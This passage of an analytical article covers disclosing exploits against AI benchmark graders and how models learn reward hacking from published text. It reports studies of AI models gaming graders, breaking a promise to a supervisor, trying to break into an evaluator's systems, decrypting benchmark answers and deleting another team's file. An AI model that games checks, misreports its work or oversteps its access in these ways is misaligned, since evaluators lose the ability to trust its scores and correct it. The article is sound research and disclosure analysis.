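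The strongest reason for a private report first is that, on at least three of the benchmarks, the flaws could let an agent run its own commands on the grading machine, and in one case take over the whole computer. The team's exploits only changed scores. But a laboratory running the benchmark can't protect its computer by distrusting a leaderboard, and it may not follow research on cheating. These are ordinary security flaws, and the usual practice of telling the maintainer first would have delayed the team only briefly. Prime Intellect followed that practice with a flaw in widely used testing software, getting fixes made and warning evaluators such as METR and AISI before it published *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* in August 2026.

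How much the release helps people who want to cheat is harder to judge. A company that reports its own model's score could already make up a number, and an exploit adds only a run that looks genuine until someone reads the log. Perfect scores on hard benchmarks would also attract attention, so a careful cheat would exploit only a few tasks. The release is more useful to contestants whose entries someone else runs, and possibly to AI models that learn from published descriptions. Wang and colleagues don't compare BenchJack with the same coding agent working without BenchJack's list of flaws. If a plain coding agent would do nearly as well when asked to find a way to cheat, BenchJack gives little help to anyone who already has such an agent.

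Some readers in online discussions thought the findings trivial. One objected that an agent with full control of a machine can obviously change what programs on that machine report, and that such problems belong in a bug report, not a research paper. The first point is true of several of the exploits, but it doesn't excuse benchmarks that gave agents this control and then trusted the results. The second point has more merit, because ten bug reports would have reached all ten maintainers, and we can't say the same of the paper. But bug reports would not have shown how often repairs fail, which is the paper's most useful finding for anyone who maintains a benchmark.

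BenchProbe, a small independent project, has already made use of the less dangerous parts of the release by checking benchmarks for the kinds of flaw that the Berkeley team catalogued. It never runs the benchmark, and its developers warn that a pass means only that it found no exploit of those kinds. This suggests that designers can benefit a good deal from the general classes of flaw without any working exploits. But they still need a tool that attacks the benchmark to search again after a patch, and that second search exposed most of the failed repairs.

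A more cautious release would have published the classes, the checklist and the success rates immediately, and given the exploits and the tool to the ten maintainers a few months before everyone else. Other benchmark designers would have had to wait for the tool or ask for it, and outside researchers could not have checked the results at first. Delaying the tool would have given limited protection, because BenchJack is essentially a commercial coding agent with good instructions, and a competent engineer who read the paper could probably have written similar instructions. But designers of other benchmarks didn't need the ten finished exploits, so withholding those until the maintainers had replied would not have disadvantaged those designers.

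## AI models that learn cheating from published descriptions

The Berkeley team's exploits are now on the public web, where AI companies collect training text for language models. A future model may therefore have been trained on a description of an exploit before it is graded. Developers can pass a trick on to a model this way by accident, whereas a student has to look for one and decide to use it. Experiments confirm that text about cheating can change what a model does. However, the experimenters used far more text than any one paper contains, and current models often cheat without such help.

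### From a web page to a test run

Someone publishes a paper, blog post or code that describes how to exploit an automated grader. A developer's crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, collects it. If the page passes the developer's filters, it becomes part of the data for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The developer then trains the model to follow instructions and behave well, a stage known as post-training. Months after publication, a similar grader scores the model, either during reinforcement learning or in a test. Something in the task leads the model to recall the exploit and use it.

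This can fail at any step. Let c be the chance that the page gets into the training data, and r the chance that the model recalls the exploit when it would work. Publication then raises the rate of cheating on that grader by roughly

c × r × (q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>0</sub>)

where q<sub>0</sub> is how often the model cheats without knowing the exploit and q<sub>1</sub> is how often it cheats with the exploit in mind. If the model would find the exploit by itself, the two rates are close and publication adds little.

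The formula covers only knowledge of a method. Text might also affect a model's inclination to cheat, for example if the model has read many accounts of similar models cheating. Researchers have mostly studied the two effects separately.

### Anthropic's documents about reward hacking

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on descriptions of cheating changes its inclination to cheat. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large sets of documents about a fictional world. In one set, Claude is driven to maximise reward and often games its graders. In the other, Claude always does what the user intended. Both sets mention reward hacking about equally often, and neither contains a demonstration of it.

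The team continued pretraining several models on one set or the other. It then gave them tasks that encouraged cutting corners, such as writing a highly persuasive phone review, and had another language model judge whether each answer counted as reward hacking.

| Model | No extra documents | "Claude never games graders" | "Claude often games graders" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL (from an internal series) | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
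| Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

Reading about a cheating Claude nearly doubled the rate in these two models. Model L, from the same series, showed no increase, and the team could not explain why. The measure was also loose, since one criterion was whether an answer used pretentious language, which an honest answer might also do.

A stricter test gave Haiku Python problems along with their grading code, which had a known weakness. The team first trained the model briefly, rewarding only correct formatting. Haiku tried to exploit the weakness in 0.09% of cases after training on documents about a cheating Claude, 0.02% with no extra documents and 0.01% after training on documents about an honest Claude. Only the version trained on documents about cheating succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

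Realistic post-training removed most of this. Exploitation of the grading code fell to zero, or close enough that the difference could be noise. Milder reward hacking stayed slightly more common, though some of those differences may also be noise. The team expects a full commercial pipeline, with several kinds of post-training, to remove more.

In a less reassuring side experiment, the team retrained models that showed almost no sign of pursuing reward after post-training, using a toy setting that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more afterwards, but those that had earlier been trained on descriptions of a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more than the others. The influence of such descriptions may therefore return if later training rewards it, even when ordinary tests no longer detect it.

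### How far artificial documents stand in for papers

The training set about a cheating Claude contained 149.9 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, and the models trained on it three times. At 15,000 tokens per research paper, that equals about 10,000 papers. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, or nearly 4,000 papers. The models also trained on this text in a separate stage after pretraining, whereas a real paper is one page among billions in the pretraining data. Hu and colleagues call the volume of text a key limitation of their work.

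The artificial documents also differ in content, because they made claims about how Claude behaves and a paper on fooling an LLM judge usually doesn't. The closest real equivalents are reports that name particular models and count how often they cheat, such as those from METR and AISI, and press coverage of those reports. If the experiment gives anyone a reason to keep quiet, that reason applies more to people who warn about cheating models than to people who publish exploits.

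*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that describing AI threats on the public internet may make autonomous AI more likely to carry them out. This goes well beyond the evidence. One more post adds almost nothing to thousands of papers' worth of text, although many authors together could add a lot. The same experiment also showed that documents about an honest Claude reduced cheating, so a developer can add documents like these to the training data as well as leave out descriptions of cheating. And if evaluators stopped reporting which models cheat, people reading the scores would no longer be warned about the cheating.

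### Knowledge that later training can build on

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported an experiment that came closer to the case of a published exploit. They continued training a model on data that included artificial documents about reward hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The order matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model tries at least once. Suppose a model succeeds with an exploit in 0.03% of its attempts, the rate in Anthropic's Python test. In a training run of 100,000 attempts, it would collect about 30 undeserved rewards, each making the next more likely, while a model that never tried the exploit would collect none. A small increase in how often a model uses an exploit before reinforcement learning can therefore become a large increase afterward.

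Training on examples of cheating is more direct than training on descriptions of it. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues released School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of such examples. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites both studies as evidence that reward hacking learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* similarly reports that models trained on mild examples later hacked in tests where doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight, although the researchers note that the models may have recognised that they were being tested.

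Models also differ in how readily they learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI had more trouble than it expected using reinforcement learning to get models to hack. It suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. When it trained models directly on examples, the GPT-OSS family generalized much more readily.

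In the training runs against LLM judges, by contrast, models found exploits without any examples. Those exploits were very short texts that a model could easily produce by chance. A publication probably helps a model in training most when the exploit is hard to find, because the publication can provide a first attempt that the model would not reach by trial and error.

A model may not need an exploit to cheat if it has read what the grader rewards. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), reports on an experiment by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. They trained two copies of a model on different artificial documents. One copy read that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other read the reverse. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to edit a file, then found it could finish its work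 only by editing that file. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% after reading that it rewarded honesty.

That effect is much larger than the one Anthropic found, and the documents described only what the grader rewarded, as benchmark developers' own documentation does, without revealing a flaw in any grader. The version of o3 came from a training run without safety training, so released models may react less strongly. But an accurate public description of a grader could affect a model that seeks reward in this way as much as a published exploit could.

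### Reading an exploit during the task

A model that can open web pages or shared files can learn an exploit by reading about it there, without having trained on it. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure how reading a cheat affects them. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. They could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

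In the condition most like reading a published exploit, agents working alone saw a successful cheat with no indication of who had written it. The number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. In the formula above, that makes q<sub>0</sub> about 7% and q<sub>1</sub> 20%. If the page were certain to enter the training data and the model recalled it one time in ten, publication would add about 1.3 percentage points to the cheating rate. The groups were small, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger.

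Approval made a bigger difference. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Disapproval did not stop the cheating. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record still cheated. Condemning an exploit right after publishing it may therefore do little to stop models from copying it.

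Agents also cheated without seeing any exploit. When their instructions included a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. An honest teammate's message that named the faulty test and restated the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. A description of a flaw can therefore deter a model that reads it mid-task, if it comes with a clear rule and without the exploit code.

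These results depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents would encounter a cheat in ordinary work.

AI models also learn cheating from published descriptions outside experiments. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that in June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions.

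### How often models cheat without being taught

In June 2025, METR described models exploiting the code that graded them. Wang and colleagues write that reward hacking now emerges spontaneously in the strongest models. The size of the problem varies greatly between tests.

In Kouremetis's audit of 22 models, 37.1% of passes involved cheating when the instructions were neutral. An LLM judge read every transcript, a program searched for patterns the judge had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The models didn't need a paper on grader flaws to cheat, but many of them searched the web for solutions that people had posted to the same puzzles. The neutral instructions didn't forbid such searches, so "cheating" is a strong word for some of them.

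Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. Under the strictest wording, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, the share of runs with a cheating attempt fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Some of those increases may be chance, because each model had only 23 tasks per condition and one extra case moves its rate by more than four points. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. The list of forbidden methods may have given some models ideas, or they may have turned to those methods once searching was off limits.

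AISI's checks in July 2026 found lower rates. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, each of the five models tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs. AISI also describes a task its staff had accidentally made impossible. The model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. Nobody knew the task was broken, so there was no published exploit for it.

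*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a step that checks the work. The models took the shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases.

In early December 2026, news outlets, including TechRadar in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than competitors' models. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched on 1 December and compares 20 models on reward hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%.

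The news mainly concerns a gap between companies, but the headlines could easily leave readers thinking that cheating is disappearing everywhere. The benchmark also counts behavior other than fooling a grader as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a large file another team was using.

A low score may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it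 very tentative.

How often Claude Opus 5.5 cheats depends heavily on the test. It cheated in none of the 84 cases Vaid examined, 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's testing, and about 30% of the time on the benchmark peralice's team is developing.

Still, one company's model cheats in under 1% of runs and another's in more than 60%. This gap would be hard to explain if published descriptions were the main cause of cheating, because developers all draw on much the same public web, though they filter their data in different ways and rarely explain how. Differences in post-training, which AISI also suspects, explain the gap more easily. Hamin and Edelman likewise point out that models may have had chances to learn reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

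### Keeping pages away from models

The easiest tool for authors who want to publish an exploit for people without teaching it to models is a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks a page for exclusion from training data. It works only if developers search for it and exclude the pages that contain it, and there is little public evidence on how consistently they do. It also protects only the copies that contain it, so it doesn't cover a journalist's explanation in new words or code that a student posts elsewhere without the string. Gray Swan's decision to keep its test items private suggests that it wouldn't trust a canary string to keep them out of training data.

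Developers could instead filter by subject and drop every page about gaming graders. That would catch paraphrases, but it would also remove checklists for benchmark designers and accounts of how to detect cheating. LLM reviewers that look for cheating need some of that information, though a developer can put it in the reviewers' instructions, as CAISI does with its rubric. Anthropic's experiment suggests that filtering would help only modestly, since ordinary post-training removed most of the effect of training on a very large amount of such text.

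Neither measure stops a model that finds the page during a test. The best-documented case involves BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. OpenAI had published the answers in encrypted form. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account, reports 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 got an answer from benchmark material. In most of them, the model found questions and answers that researchers had quoted in papers and blog posts. In two cases, it guessed that it was taking a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answers.

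The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* explains that the decryption key was in publicly available code. When the model's web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, the model found another copy on Hugging Face. *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that using a public key is hardly breaking encryption. That is right, and it explains why the protection failed. This kind of encryption keeps answers from crawlers, which only copy text, and from people who might see them by accident, but not from an agent that can read the instructions and write a program.

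The leaked pages raised the model's score only slightly. When Anthropic blocked them and reran the 11 questions, the model got 8 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. But in a separate run, Anthropic's improved detector found three unintended solutions that its original detector had missed, so the count of 11 may also be too low.

Gated datasets, which readers can open only after registering, stop most crawlers and would have stopped Claude unless it had an account. The protection fails once someone posts a public copy. An agent using a registered user's account may also get in.

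Encryption would work better if the maintainer kept the key and gave it only to people who asked. An author could then openly publish the flaw's general class, its measured effects and the rule it breaks, and put the working example in the encrypted file. This could keep a hard-to-find exploit out of the next generation of models. It would achieve very little if models already discover the exploit in training, and the maintainer would do better to spend the time repairing the grader.

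## Where grader flaws can be reported and what journals and conferences require

A grader flaw can be fixed only after someone who can change the grader learns about it. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software reports it to the vendor and agrees on a deadline. It is harder to know whom to contact about an LLM judge, and the recipient may not consider a wrong score a flaw.

Suppose a university researcher finds a style of empty answer that gets high marks from the LLM judge behind a popular benchmark. The benchmark's maintainers wrote the judge's instructions, but the underlying model belongs to an AI company that sells access to it. Hundreds of other teams have copied the instructions into their own tests. The trick also works, less reliably, on two rival companies' models. The researcher has a draft paper and wants to tell the right people before publishing it.

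### Who could fix it

The maintainers are the obvious people to tell first. They can reword the instructions, switch to another model or label suspect entries, as AlpacaEval's maintainer did. But they can't retrain the company's model, they may not know who copied their instructions, and some will have moved on to other work.

CERT/CC, which coordinates software disclosures, describes a harder case of the same kind in *Why We Wrote This Guide*. The case involved a warning about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its errors. All such classifiers were vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model misjudge them. The inventors of gradient descent didn't run the affected products, and nobody had a list of the companies that did. CERT/CC concluded that the usual approach, which assumes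 the vendor is best placed to fix a flaw, may not suit some problems in machine learning.

The researcher has an easier task, with one benchmark team and three companies to contact. But only a public notice is likely to reach the hundreds of teams using copies, who are like the unknown companies in CERT/CC's case.

### What AI companies accept

Many AI companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the reporting policies of 264 AI companies drawn from the product lists of the market research firm Gartner. They searched for each policy in the contact files that websites publish for security researchers, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches.

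Of the companies studied, 96 (36%) had no apparent way to report a flaw. Another 40% paid for reports, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that supply models, only 8% had no channel and 48% mentioned AI.

Piao and colleagues then counted how often the policies explicitly accepted or excluded particular kinds of AI flaw. These are the kinds closest to a grader exploit, with unauthorised data access for comparison:

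| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact) | 1 | 6 |

The study has no category for wrong scores. If the empty answer works because the judge treats it as instructions, the researcher can report it as prompt injection and has a fair chance of being taken seriously. If the judge just gives higher scores to that style of writing, the flaw looks more like a hallucination, which most of these policies exclude, even though it misleads the benchmark's readers just as much.

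Companies said they excluded AI flaws because the model was behaving as expected, the report showed no security impact, the result could not be reproduced, or no direct fix existed. With a benchmark, researchers can easily show that a result is reproducible by running the exploit on hundreds of questions and reporting how often it works. Security impact is harder to show, because an inflated chatbot ranking doesn't cause anyone to lose data.

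The counts are small, and a company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had such a policy and fixed a prompt injection flaw. But Piao and colleagues describe an earlier team that reported a text-encoding weakness to several suppliers of commercial language models. The team received little response, and most of the suppliers had not fixed the weakness at the time.

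### The main laboratories' policies

OpenAI has several reporting channels, but none is well suited to reporting a wrong score. In March OpenAI (2026) launched a bounty for safety problems that aren't conventional security flaws. It accepts prompt injection if the attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information at least half the time. An exploit like Zheng's null model, which won about 77% of its comparisons, could meet the reliability requirement, but it would be hard to describe a high score as a hijacked agent. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

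OpenAI's security bounty is also unsuitable. Its rules, as archived in July 2024, excluded the content of model responses because such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed," and asked people to use a separate form. OpenAI's policy on public identification numbers for vulnerabilities also excludes model behaviour. A report about the judge would therefore probably go through a general form, with no reward and no public record.

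OpenAI pays for reports of some problems with model behaviour. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its safeguards against biological misuse. So a flaw without a simple patch can still earn a bounty if the company considers the harm serious enough.

The other laboratories' policies, as Piao and colleagues quoted them in 2025, didn't mention wrong scores either. Anthropic invited reports of any safety concern about its Claude models. Microsoft accepted inputs that produce "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output", which could cover the empty answer if the judge overrates it every time. Meta excluded results that researchers could not consistently reproduce.

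Google's stated reason for excluding jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session. But an exploit against an LLM judge changes a result in someone else's session, because the person who writes the answer is not the person who relies on the mark. A researcher reporting a judge flaw to Google could reasonably begin with that point.

### Public vulnerability databases

Software flaws often receive a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that people can tell when they are discussing the same flaw. If the judge's flaw had a number, teams that copied the judge's instructions could look it up without knowing the researcher or the paper.

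*On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, discusses what would follow from giving CVE numbers to machine-learning flaws. The institute, CERT/CC's parent, later set up an AI Security Incident Response Team. At a security conference in 2024, the team's leaders described its first months of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The team focused mainly on AI in sensitive areas such as infrastructure and national security, which have little to do with chatbot rankings.

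Also in 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed a separate process for flaws that don't fit the usual definition of a vulnerability. It would include automated checks of reports and an independent panel to settle disputes. A panel would be useful for grader flaws, because a company can always reply that the mark was its model's judgment of the answer. One of them acknowledged in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the process was untested, and said a public testing event would try out parts of it.

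Some grader flaws already qualify as ordinary security vulnerabilities. If a tested agent can run its own commands on the grading machine, the existing system for reporting vulnerabilities can handle the report, and nobody has to decide whether a score is wrong. Prime Intellect's private warnings about such a flaw led to fixes.

### A standard report that anyone can send

In 2024, AI and security researchers held a workshop on how outsiders should test AI systems. A group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT published the resulting proposals in 2025, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) summarises them. The group wanted a standard template for reporting flaws, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a coordination center to pass reports to everyone affected. Recipients would subscribe to tags, so Meta, for instance, could follow reports about a particular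 version of its Llama model.

Tags would suit the imagined case well. The researcher could tag the judge's model and the benchmark, and any team using a copy of the judge could subscribe to those tags, so the researcher wouldn't need to know who the teams were.

A working system followed in June 2026. For Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, the first step was to compare 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and databases of AI incidents. Only three let people report anonymously. Four accepted reports about only one company's systems, and the forms differed greatly in length:

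| Recipient | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (security bounty) | Its own | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic | Its own | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google (AI bounty) | Its own | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI) | Any | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 |

If the researcher's three companies were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reporting to them, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database would involve five forms with 37 or 38 required fields in total, most of them for much the same information. FLARE-AI has six required fields. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which people must report elsewhere. Their answers determine which further questions appear. They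 can then download the report in a machine-readable format or have the system send it to chosen recipients. The site doesn't keep a copy by default.

FLARE-AI accepts reports of all kinds of flaws, and it counts undesirable effects as flaws, as well as breaches of safety and security. A wrong score should therefore qualify. But the companies that receive the reports still apply their own rules, so OpenAI could decide that even a well-organised report is out of scope.

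CERT/CC's connection to the system may matter more. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that reports can go straight into the platform CERT/CC uses for software flaws. CERT/CC staff review the reports, arrange disclosure with the affected developers if they think it is warranted, and can issue CVE numbers. It is not yet clear whether they will issue one for a judge that gives undeserved marks.

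Longpre and colleagues improved the form by consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations and having security researchers try early versions on real flaws they had found. The team has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form's list of recipients includes dozens of companies, agencies and databases, but probably not a benchmark run by three former students. A researcher would have to e-mail the downloaded report to that benchmark's maintainers.

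Sending a report to many organisations also makes a leak more likely. As an illustration, suppose that each recipient has probability l of leaking it, independently of the others. With k recipients, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − l)<sup>k</sup>

If l is 2%, this is about 6% for three recipients and 18% for ten. Longpre and colleagues also warn that attackers might target a system that collects information about unfixed flaws. The researcher can reduce this risk by sending the general description to everyone and the working example only to people who can repair the judge.

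### Legal protection for testers

Researchers may break an AI company's terms of service by looking for flaws in its grader. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, points out that these terms may forbid reverse engineering or automatic data collection, and that broad readings of them can deter researchers. An automated search for an exploit could count as automatic data collection, because it sends the grader thousands of answers and records the marks. Terms can also restrict publication, as Perelman said ETS's did for the classroom version of its essay scorer.

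The usual remedy is a safe harbor, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbors in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the rest, which implies that about 54 of the 264 companies, or one in five, offer one. Bugcrowd supports wider protection, and so do Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. Bugcrowd and HackerOne both make money from bug bounties and would benefit from more testing.

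A company's safe harbor may not help a researcher if it covers only the flaws the company accepts. It also doesn't bind other companies, so a researcher could be safe from the model's owner and still break the rules of the site that runs the leaderboard.

Leaderboard operators have good reason to limit such tests, because an experiment on a live ranking can mislead its readers. A sensible safe harbor for graders would let people test freely on their own copies and ask them to tell the operators before submitting anything to the live grader.

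### Is all this too slow for a benchmark bug?

Someone who has found a faulty test in an open-source benchmark could reasonably consider these channels excessive. A public bug report takes a few minutes to write, and SWE-bench's maintainers had a fix about two weeks after Kahn posted his report. A coordinator has to read the report, decide whether it matters, find the affected parties and wait for them to respond.

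AI may lengthen the queue of vulnerability reports awaiting review. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) observes that models can now produce these reports at machine speed, while maintainers still have to reconstruct the conditions and decide whether a defect is exploitable. If coordinators receive thousands of plausible reports about dangerous software, they will not prioritize a flaw in a chatbot ranking.

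I think the objection is right for most benchmark bugs. If one active team controls the whole grader and the flaw doesn't put anyone's computer at risk, the finder should write to that team or post on its public page, preferably with a fix, because going through CERT/CC would only add delay.

The imagined judge is different because several organisations are responsible for parts of the problem and hundreds of others have copied the judge. A bug report on the benchmark's page would reach the maintainers but probably not the companies. A FLARE-AI report has only six required fields, and the researcher can send it without waiting for a coordinator's decision. A judge exploit is also easier to check than many software flaws, because the maintainers can submit the example and see what mark it gets.

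A researcher who formally reports a flaw can still warn the public within days and keep the exploit private until an agreed date. If the company replies that wrong scores are out of scope, the researcher should still publish the exploit on that date.

### What conferences ask of authors

Research on AI graders appears mostly at conferences, which can reject a paper whose authors behaved badly. Their organisers revise the rules every year. In 2025 three of the most relevant conferences had these requirements:

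| Conference | Discussion of possible harm | Notice to affected parties | Sharing artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A checklist on ethics, social effects and safeguards for risky releases | Not a checklist question | Encouraged; authors could decline with a reason, but new benchmarks needed their code and data |
| ICML | An impact statement, for which one standard sentence was often enough | Left to the authors | Encouraged |
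| USENIX Security | A discussion of the ethics of the research | Authors who found vulnerabilities had to discuss disclosure | Expected, with a justification for anything withheld |

USENIX Security probably expected more about disclosure because it is a computer security conference. A paper on LLM judges can be submitted to any of the three conferences, and its authors might be asked about warning vendors at one but not at another.

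An impact statement can be useful when authors take it seriously. Longpre and colleagues used the one in their ICML paper to discuss attackers and the risk that their system would favour large organisations. But authors can discuss harm without mentioning whether they warned anyone privately, as the papers on the null model and BenchJack did.

Conference rules also tend to apply too late, because machine learning researchers often post papers online months before the conference. Huang's and Min's papers on Chatbot Arena were public in January 2025 and appeared at ICML in July. A reviewer who objected to publishing the attack could have kept the paper out of the conference, but it was already online. To influence disclosure, a conference would have to ask about it at submission and discourage authors from posting exploits for unfixed flaws before then.

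### When the artifact contains the exploit

Conferences ask for artifacts so that readers don't have to take results on trust. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives another reason to provide exploits. It points out that many attacks on machine learning ignored practical obstacles, such as getting access to the system, and concludes that people who disclose such flaws should try harder to provide working exploits.

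That argument is weaker for a public LLM judge, which researchers can usually access. They can run the exploit through the benchmark's official procedure and show that it works under real conditions. But outsiders need the text that fooled the judge to repeat the measurement exactly, and anyone who has that text can submit it to a leaderboard.

The researcher could still release much of the artifact from the start, including the code that runs the judge, the ordinary answers used for comparison and the marks for every question. The exploit text and any program that searches for new versions of it would stay private until the agreed date. The researcher would also need to remove the exploit from the full logs, because they record everything submitted to the judge.

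In 2025, NeurIPS let authors withhold code if they gave a reason, and USENIX Security let them withhold an artifact if they justified it. Waiting for the maintainers to repair the judge is a good reason for a few months, but a poor one if the authors never set a release date or the maintainers have said they won't repair it.

If a conference asks benchmark designers to make their data open, they may end up publishing the reference answers too, which conflicts with NIST's advice to consider sharing written solutions only on request. Exempting the reference answers and a private set of test questions would resolve most of the conflict, provided reviewers could inspect both.

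For papers that attack graders, conferences could add a short question to their forms asking whom the authors told, on what date, what the reply was, and when they will release anything they have withheld. The answers would have filled the gaps in the RobustJudge team's account of its report to Alibaba.

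## Withholding the exploit and still being believed

An author waiting for a fix may have to withhold an exploit for a few months, and some benchmark organisations withhold theirs indefinitely. Readers then have to decide whether to believe a result they can't reproduce, and authors need a way to convince them without releasing the exploit.

### What MLCommons publishes and what it keeps

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has one of the most detailed policies on this. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that starts with 264 plainly harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm. MLCommons sent eight models that anyone can download the original requests, then versions rewritten with known jailbreaks. A group of LLM judges flagged as harmful 11.08% of the answers to the original requests and 18.65% of the answers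 to the rewritten ones. MLCommons calls the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap.

| | Public | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and resilience gap; results by type of harm and type of attack for all models together | Each model's results by type of harm and type of attack |
| Attacks | Broad categories | The attacks used, the rewritten requests and the code |
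| LLM judges | The stages of judging, the scoring rules and the error rates | The models used, their instructions and their thresholds |

Even this is more open than an earlier version, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which left out the names of the tested models.

MLCommons keeps its exact prompts secret because publishing them would make misuse easier and because developers could train their models on them. The second reason also applies to the judges' instructions, since a developer who knew them could tune a model to score well without making it any safer.

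MLCommons took its attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions rather than inventing them, which weakens the misuse argument for withholding them. However, it also tried several settings of each attack and kept the settings that worked best on three models, so its collection would save a misuser a good deal of testing. Waiting for a fix wouldn't help much, because developers can't repair the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

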